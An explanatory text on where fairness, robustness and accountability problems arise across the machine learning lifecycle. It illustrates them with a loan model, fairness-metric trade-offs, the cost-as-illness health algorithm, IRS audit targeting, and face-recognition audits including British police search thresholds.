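# Where fairness, robustness and accountability problems arise across the machine learning lifecycle

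## The stages of a machine learning system and three ways it can fail

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To predict which borrowers will fail to repay, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as refusing anyone with three missed payments. With machine learning, the programmer instead gives a computer records showing many past borrowers' incomes, debts and occupations (the features) and whether each loan was repaid (the label). A training procedure then adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished function, called the model, computes a score from a new applicant's features, such as a 12 per cent chance of default.

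Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use such scores in decisions about people, and some of those decisions go wrong. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, argue that the usual explanation, biased data, is too vague to act on, because people make a long series of choices in producing the data and more choices once the data exist. Practitioners call the whole series the machine learning lifecycle. A poor choice at any point can make a system unfair or brittle, or leave nobody answerable for what it does.

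### Eight stages of a loan model

Researchers divide the lifecycle differently. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) uses four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) uses six, from data collection to the model's scoring of a real case. Both schemes start with data, after someone has already decided to have a model and chosen what it will predict. A division into eight stages includes those two earlier decisions. A bank that wants help with consumer loans would go through the eight stages as follows.

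At the *decision to build*, the bank asks whether a model would improve on what its loan officers do now, and whether it has the data, money and staff to build and maintain one. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a viability assessment, and it can lead the bank to decide against building a model.

*Problem formulation* turns the bank's aim into something a computer can predict. The bank wants creditworthy customers, but its records have no column for creditworthiness, so it has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as whether a borrower missed a payment. The bank also chooses which features are acceptable and which people the predictions will cover.

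The main decisions in *data collection* are whose records to use and how to measure what goes into them. The bank's own files show repayment only for people it lent to, not for applicants it turned away.

*Data preparation* makes the records usable. If an applicant's credit history has gaps, the team must either fill them with estimates or drop the applicant. The team may merge detailed job titles into broad occupations. It also splits the data for training and testing. In Suresh and Guttag's version of the loan example, 600 of 1,000 records are used to train models, 100 to compare candidate models, and 300 are held back until the final test.

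During *training*, the team chooses the kind of function to fit and the penalty for prediction errors that the procedure should minimise. The team usually trains several models and keeps the one that does best on the comparison records.

*Evaluation* requires choosing a measure and test data. Applicants worry about being refused loans they would have repaid, while lenders worry about loans that go bad. A common summary measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks borrowers, so halving every predicted probability would not change it.

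In *deployment*, the bank starts using the model in its loan decisions. It sets a threshold, the risk above which it refuses a loan, and decides whether a loan officer may overrule the model and how a refused applicant can appeal. In *monitoring*, the last stage, the bank decides whether anyone will keep checking the model, how often, and what change would prompt a repair.

These stages do not follow a strict order. Ashmore and colleagues describe a spiral, in which the team returns to training or to the data when a model fails its tests. The bank also sees repayments only from the people it lends to, so its refusals affect the records available for the next model.

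### Fairness, robustness and accountability

A system is fair if its errors, benefits and burdens fall acceptably across groups of people. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 20 in every 100 reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood and 5 in every 100 from another. This measured difference in rates between groups is called a disparity. Whether it is unfair depends on what is acceptable, and people judge that differently. Removing the disparity would not guarantee fairness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, notes that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

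Robustness means that a system keeps working when inputs, users or conditions differ from those it was built and tested on. Systems that lack it are called brittle, and they usually fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the features change, as when a bank starts to attract younger applicants. In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, while the features of people with each outcome stay much the same. In concept shift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes. For example, after rents rise, the same income and debt may carry a higher risk than before.

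A model can fail this way while its main performance measure still looks good. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 134,804 loans made in 2013 through the American lender LendingClub, then tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, so the AUROC stayed stable, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched actual default rates. A lender that set interest rates from those probabilities would have mispriced its loans. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount on a logarithmic scale removed most of the mismatch, though the team could not establish its cause from the public data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration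 in Credit Risk* (2026) offers a procedure for narrowing down why a credit model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The procedure tests first for a change in the mix of applicants, then for covariate shift, and attributes only the remaining deterioration to decay in the model itself.

Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to answer for a system's results. Much of the literature uses a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024), in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or customer, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) stresses that this obligation must be enforceable. A voluntary explanation or a published description of the model is not enough. Under the test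 in Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), the forum must also be able to discuss the information with the actor and sanction the actor.

If the bank bought its model from a software company, the company is the developer, which builds the model, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it on people. When a refused applicant asks for a reason, the branch manager might say that the score came from the company, and the company might say that the bank chose the threshold. The applicant then has nobody with whom to contest the decision, even if the model is accurate and its errors are evenly spread.

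### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag divide "biased data" into seven sources of harm, each arising at its own point in the lifecycle. The table matches these sources to the eight stages, with an illustration from the loan model.

| Source | Stage | What goes wrong | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data collection, from causes that lie further back | Accurate data record an unjust world | Past pay discrimination lowers women's recorded incomes |
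| Representation bias | Data collection | The sample holds too few people of some kind | Few past borrowers were recent immigrants |
| Measurement bias | Problem formulation and data collection | A proxy is poor, or fits some groups worse than others | Late payment stands in for failure to repay |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One model covers groups for whom a feature means different things | Irregular income is a warning sign in a clerk and normal in a farmer |
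| Learning bias | Training | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | A smaller, cheaper model drops rare patterns |
| Evaluation bias | Evaluation | Test data or measures do not reflect the people the model will score | Test records come from one city |
| Deployment bias | Deployment | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Staff use a default score to set credit limits |

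Most of these have occurred in real systems. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India. A model trained on it did worse on some kinds of image, such as bridegrooms, when the pictures came from under-sampled countries. Learning bias can result from well-meant engineering such as pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it. Pruning can reduce accuracy mainly on rare kinds of case, because a model with limited capacity retains the patterns most common in its training data. Deployment bias has arisen in American courts, which have used scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences, although the scores were not designed for that purpose.

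The scheme has no category for the decision to build a system, only a remark that not deploying one is sometimes better. It also has no category for monitoring, and it covers data preparation only in that measurement bias includes the way a team computes its features. It covers robustness where an outdated or unrepresentative sample harms part of the population, but a model that gets worse for everybody in a recession has no obvious place. It does not include accountability as a source of problems. Later work has largely kept these boundaries. For example, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, condense the list into five types of bias, from data to deployment, and ask people which harms they would expect from each.

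### Fairness measures and their conflict

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups. The model flags some of them as likely to default, and the bank already knows who did. Each borrower falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether they defaulted. The common fairness measures are ratios of the counts in these categories.

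| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulted, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Repaid, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Repaid, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate: flagged, out of everyone | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR): flagged, out of those who repaid | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR): not flagged, out of those who defaulted | 20% | 20% |
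| Precision (PPV): defaulted, out of those flagged | 80% | 80% |

"Positive" here means default, the event the model predicts. Some authors count repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives, so comparing figures requires checking which definition each source uses.

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since 80 per cent of flagged borrowers default in each. The model also misses the same share of defaulters. Yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to get a wrongful flag as one in group B. The cause is the base rate, written p, which is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome: 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation:

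FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN default, and the model correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who repaid gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The formula holds for any model, so better engineering cannot remove the constraint unless it achieves perfect prediction. If the bank raised group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent to match group A's, and still missed only a fifth of defaulters, precision in group B would fall to 50 per cent.

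The formula helped to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk labels nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova used the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended, to show that with such base rates equal precision must bring unequal error rates. However, COMPAS data record arrests, and Suresh and Guttag argue that heavier policing of minority communities distorts arrests as a measure of crime. If they are right, the base rate p in the formula depends partly on how the label was measured.

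Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that have no threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 30 per cent of the people in each group who receive a score of 30 per cent have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome do too. All three conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates, and they hold approximately only when the data are close to one of those cases.

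*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that groups can still have equal precision and equal false negative rates if their false positive rates differ, as in the table above. Setting a separate threshold for each group can instead equalise both error rates, but makes precision unequal. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, lowering the second group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 brings both groups' error rates to between 26 and 29 per cent. By Chouldechova's formula, precision in the second group then drops to about 54 per cent, compared with 73 per cent in the first.

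Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further and prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. Whenever the data of two groups differ, some comparison not on the list will show a difference, even if the base rates are equal. Their proof counts any difference in the groups' features as a possible criterion, including many that nobody would call an injustice. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a completed checklist, but weaker evidence that every model wrongs somebody. They also show that approximate fairness is attainable, but that it reduces predictive power, and does so more as the gap in base rates grows.

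### Why a gap does not reveal its stage

If the bank refuses everyone the model flags, it approves 80 per cent of group B and 50 per cent of group A. Quite different histories could have produced these approval rates.

The problem may be the choice of target. Suppose the bank's label counts any payment more than 30 days late as a default, and group A includes many seasonal workers who pay late but in full. The label then overstates their risk, and collecting more records labeled the same way will not help. The fix is to redefine default, which is part of problem formulation.

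A model can also fail when the label is sound but the training data includes too few people from one group. If most past borrowers came from group B, the model may predict outcomes for group A less accurately. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. A bank that lends only to people with very low risk scores would then turn away many reliable applicants from group A because their scores are closer to the middle. In this case, better data on group A would help.

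At another bank, the label and sample are both good. The gap between the groups appeared when managers, after a bad year, cut the highest acceptable risk from 20 to 10 per cent. Thirty per cent of applicants from group A score between those two figures, but almost nobody from group B does. Because the gap arose at deployment, retraining the model on more records would not remove it.

Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical colleagues who each try to fix a model by adding more data on women. The first has a model that misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, and the added records improve it. The second has a hiring model that rates women lower. Adding more women has no effect because the labels are ratings by people who had marked women down.

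A bank cannot distinguish such cases by approval rates alone. It can check whether late payers eventually repaid, compare the AUROC in each group, and recompute approvals at other thresholds. People seldom find the right check unaided. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students with prior machine learning training a lecture on the lifecycle, then asked them to trace a harm to its cause. One team blamed a child-welfare tool's coarse racial categories but gave no mechanism by which these would raise Black families' scores. Another, working on lending, blamed developers' biases. This was a single class with half an hour for the exercise, but professionals have struggled too. Under a 2020 agreement with the lender Upstart and the civil rights organisation NAACP, the law firm Relman Colfax investigated Upstart's lending model and found a gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants.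 The firm then tried one combination of features after another to find a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. It found a candidate with some loss of performance, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model.

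## Choosing what to predict: health spending used as a measure of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complicated health problems a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to score their patients and look for candidates among the high scorers. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The study doesn't name the tool, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as Optum's ImpactPro.

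### Why the model predicted cost

The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

Ideally, the score would measure how much the programme would help each patient. No record contains that, because it depends on how the same patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the people with the greatest health needs will benefit most. Records contain no single measure of need either, so the developer chose a proxy, the patient's total medical spending over the coming year. The model predicted this spending from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer excluded race from the model's inputs.

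Predicting cost was defensible because insurers already record it, sicker patients usually cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Evaluating tools this way cannot show whether spending is a good measure of illness.

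### Equal cost and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

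Yet the model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the model's predictions against actual spending would have found almost no racial disparity.

The two results are consistent because the same amount of illness led to less spending on Black patients. Among people with equal numbers of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The study did not establish why. Everyone in it had insurance, but earlier research suggests that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one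 trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

A more accurate model of cost would not have helped, since it would have predicted the lower spending more closely. In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, using spending to measure illness is measurement bias, and it entered at problem formulation.

### How to test a target

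The test that exposed the fault also works for other systems. A hypothetical clinic has six patients and four programme places. In group A, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year. Patients in group B live further away and miss more appointments, so each condition leads to only $1,400. The clinic's model predicts spending perfectly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual spending | Place if ranked by spending | Place if ranked by conditions |
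|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | 3 | $6,000 | Yes | No |
| B1 | 5 | $7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B2 | 4 | $5,600 | No | Yes |
| B3 | 3 | $4,200 | No | No |

Ranking by spending puts A3 ahead of B2, who is sicker. To detect this problem, an analyst first writes down the programme's purpose, treating illness, and chooses a measure of illness other than the model's label, such as the number of chronic conditions. The analyst then compares patients from the two groups who have the same score. In a larger clinic with the same spending pattern, patients with a predicted cost of $7,000 would average 3.5 chronic conditions in group A and 5 in group B.

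The last step is to make the same comparison using the label, health spending. Both groups spend exactly $7,000 but differ on the independent measure, so the problem is the target. If group B had spent more than the model predicted, the model would be making errors about group B, and better data might correct them.

A developer could do most of this analysis before training a model by plotting spending against chronic conditions for each racial group. The developer would need health records as well as claims, and data on patients' race. The disparity arose even though the model did not use race as a feature, and it would have been hidden without data on race.

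The independent measure can have the same flaw as the target. A condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. If that was true of Black patients in the hospital study, the real gap was wider than 4.8 to 3.8. This is a good reason to use several measures, as Obermeyer's team did with its blood tests.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) takes further tests from the social sciences. A target has face validity if it looks like a measure of the right thing, as health spending easily does. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Spending does so across all patients taken together, which is why comparing groups matters. A target has discriminant validity if it can be told apart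 from related but different concepts. Spending does badly on this test because it mixes need for care with access to care. A target has predictive validity if it forecasts some later, related event. The paper also suggests that developers imagine an oracle that could answer any question about the future. They write down what they would ask it, list the outcomes that the data contain, and consider for which people those outcomes are most likely to differ from the oracle's answer.

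Stating the right question is itself hard. In the class exercise that Black and colleagues ran, some students on the organ transplant team described their task as deciding who should receive a transplant, and others as predicting who would. A model trained on past transplants can only do the second. Working data scientists also have to make do with the outcomes available to them. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who described past projects and then judged which outcomes in a supplied dataset would make better or worse targets. "Bricolage" means building something from whatever materials are available.

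### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way but with different labels: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
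|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. However, the selected patients accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, down from 16.5 per cent, so a hospital that cared only about its budget might still prefer the model that predicts cost.

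The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a different calculation than the 26.7 per cent achieved by a retrained model. The team took the original tool's selections at the 97th percentile and replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This required patients' actual conditions, which are not available when a model makes its predictions. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore shows the size of the original disparity.

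Doctors' discretion did little to correct the score. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. If the patients with the worst predicted health had been chosen, it would have been 29.2 per cent.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two sides then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. In tests on past data, the new label cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 they were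 still developing a version for use.

### Tax audits: whether someone underpaid, or by how much

A target can also rank people in the wrong order even when it is measured accurately. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit fewer than one in a hundred taxpayers, and since the 1970s it has used models to help choose whom to audit. The models have traditionally predicted a yes-or-no outcome, whether a person misreported their tax.

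Suppose one taxpayer has a 95 per cent chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 40 per cent chance of owing an extra $50,000. A model that predicts whether a taxpayer owes more ranks the first higher, while one that predicts the expected amount ranks the second higher, because 40 per cent of $50,000 is $20,000 and 95 per cent of $500 is only $475.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two targets on about 71,900 tax returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had audited at random. Random audits matter because ordinary audits cover only people the agency already suspects. They trained a random forest, a standard method, for each target and used each model to select the top 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years.

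The yes-or-no model, which predicted whether someone had underpaid by more than $200, selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth. Its audits would have found about $3 billion a year. The model that predicted the amount underpaid shifted audits towards high earners and would have found about $10 billion. Higher earners misreport more often and by larger sums, but their misreporting is harder to predict, so a model that selects near-certain cases leaves them out.

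The team also tried keeping the yes-or-no target and forcing the model to have similar error rates across income groups, but this worked much less well than changing the target. Revenue fell to about $0.5 billion, and the model still chose too few of the highest earners.

With the amount owed as the target, however, 23 per cent of audits would have found no significant underpayment, compared with 3.5 per cent before, so many more honest taxpayers would have been audited. The audits would also have cost the IRS about $500 million instead of $80 million, because it checks many low earners by post but sends examiners to high earners. When the researchers limited spending to $125 million and chose the returns with the best predicted gain per dollar, nearly all the audits went to people on lower incomes, whichever target they used. Their models only approximate the IRS's own, which are confidential,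 so the results do not show how far the agency's choice of target has shaped its actual audits.

### Whether to build a system at all

In both cases, the researchers looked for a better target and assumed that a model was worth having, but sometimes no target is suitable. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict criminality from a photograph of a face. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call such tasks conceptually impossible because the data have no plausible connection to what is being predicted. Adding more photographs or a fairness constraint would not create that connection.

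"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that debates about the ethics of a system tend to assume that it works. The paper reviews 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, including Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. It argues that if a product does not work, nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its harms. The cases came from a collection of incidents and controversies, so they illustrate how systems fail but cannot show what proportion of systems do.

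Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems, those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. They call this predictive optimization. It covers a model that predicts applicants' college grades, but not software that applies fixed eligibility rules. They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student who is likely to drop out because of a move to another city will not benefit from tutoring.
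- The target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The training data differ from the people the system will score.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict from any records.
- Differences between groups remain after technical corrections.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The team searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight, including ImpactPro. It concluded that all seven objections apply to all eight systems, and that developers should therefore have to justify a system before anyone uses it. Some of the evidence is thin, as with Velogica, which scores life insurance applicants and for which every entry relies on research into similar systems or on the team's own analysis. The team called such systems "presumptively illegitimate"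 in the draft's abstract, but wrote in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that they fail on their own terms. The argument also allows for exceptions, since a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has much less to justify than a court deciding whom to detain.

Supporters of prediction mainly reply that the alternatives may be worse. Human decisions are inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and officials may never state what they are trying to achieve. Fixed rules can be crude, and governments seldom test whether they work. Supporters also argue that a biased model is easier to correct than a biased person. The health case partly supports this, because a new label removed most of the measured disparity, while doctors' discretion removed little or none.

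Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But they point out that simple formulas, which staff can work out by hand, are often about as accurate as machine learning, and that governments could test their rules. Where nobody can predict success well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

The hospital study does not show which side is right about care management. Its doctors were asked to consider patients whom the score had already picked out, so we don't know whom they would have chosen without it. A fair comparison would need the results of the existing procedure, measured in the same way as the model's. A score can be rejected in practice, though, as happened with one proposed for allocating kidneys in the United States. It would have ranked patients by how many years of life a transplant was likely to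 give them. It was rejected partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive for people to look after their kidneys.

### Checklists for the first two stages

Several organisations have published questions to ask before building a system. The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* tells staff to confirm that a problem needs AI, then choose the simplest approach that works. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024) helps health and welfare agencies judge early proposals on value, feasibility, bias and responsible use. Wang and colleagues turned their objections into 27 questions, which campaigners can also use to challenge a system.

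There is little evidence that such lists lead to better decisions. Coston and colleagues describe their questions about validity as a skeleton that still needs feedback from practitioners. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed a toolkit for public agencies with the kinds of people who would use it. That should make the questions easier to understand and answer, but it does not show that agencies with the toolkit reject more bad proposals. The guidebook's website labels version 1 a work in progress. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving teams a mix of past proposals, including some that had failed in use, and comparing the choices of teams with and without the checklist.

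## Collecting data: face recognition and the people its datasets left out

Even when a team has chosen a sound prediction target, the people in its training data may not resemble the people the system will be used on. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias. The best-known case is in face analysis software.

### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labelled the face in a photograph as male or female. None of them described its training data or published results on a standard test. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three.

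"Gender Shades" first examined two collections of photographs that researchers were using to test face software, IJB-A and Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, although a US government agency had released it as the most geographically diverse set of faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, and countries where most people have either very dark or very light skin. Three people labelled every portrait by sex and by skin type on dermatology's six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The team used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between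 countries and each covers many shades of skin. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the set.

The table gives the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
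| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so the team repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in this subset and made no errors on the other groups.

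### How the errors arise and how a test can hide them

Training reduces the average error over the whole sample, so larger groups count for more. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training faces have lighter skin and 50 have darker skin. If an adjustment corrects errors on 2 per cent of the lighter-skinned faces and introduces errors on 10 per cent of the darker-skinned ones, it removes 19 errors and adds 5, so the training procedure will keep it.

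Common ways of collecting photographs can leave some groups underrepresented. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years the standard test for face recognition, consisted of celebrities and was, by one estimate, 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white. Developers also often use a face-detection program to gather photographs from the web, so any face the program misses is left out of the dataset. Default camera settings add to the problem because they often expose lighter skin better than darker skin.

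A test set with the same gaps as the training data will make the model look more accurate than it is. If the Pilot Parliaments portraits had contained the four groups in the same proportions as IJB-A, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3, and IBM's 5.1 instead of 12.1. Both systems would have misclassified darker-skinned women just as often, but the test set would have included so few of them that these errors would have had little effect on the overall rate.

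The audit could more easily show who was misclassified than why. Face++ made very few errors on darker-skinned men, so skin tone alone cannot explain its failures. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data, but only the companies could check this.

### What the companies changed and what NIST measured

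The companies improved their products within about a year. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17.0 per cent at IBM. The rates were much higher at two companies that the original audit had not covered, 31.4 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos, which suggests that public embarrassment contributed to the improvement. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training and test data and improved the classifier, so its results don't show how much the new data contributed. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender.

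Recognising a person means deciding whether two photographs show the same face, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST, the US standards agency, ran 189 recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. Many of the algorithms produced false positives, or matches between two different people, 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. Rates were generally high for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and low for Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data is a cause, although NIST had no access to it.

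The gaps have not closed. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists for the system that performed best as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate among West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. NIST uses age and region groups of this kind. A ratio between two such extreme groups can be huge even when both rates are small, so it is a poor guide to how many people the software would wrongly match in practice.

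### Police face search at different thresholds

For face recognition by British police, both the rates and the consequences are known in some detail. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Officers can use software from the company Cognitec to compare these photographs with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold for officers to examine. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police ran about 25,000 such searches a month.

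The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. In the table, the hit rate is the share of the first set of searches that returned the right person, and the false positive rate is the share of the second set that returned anyone.

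| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

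A false positive may make a suspect of someone in the database who resembles the actual suspect. Most of the people a search wrongly returns belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture.

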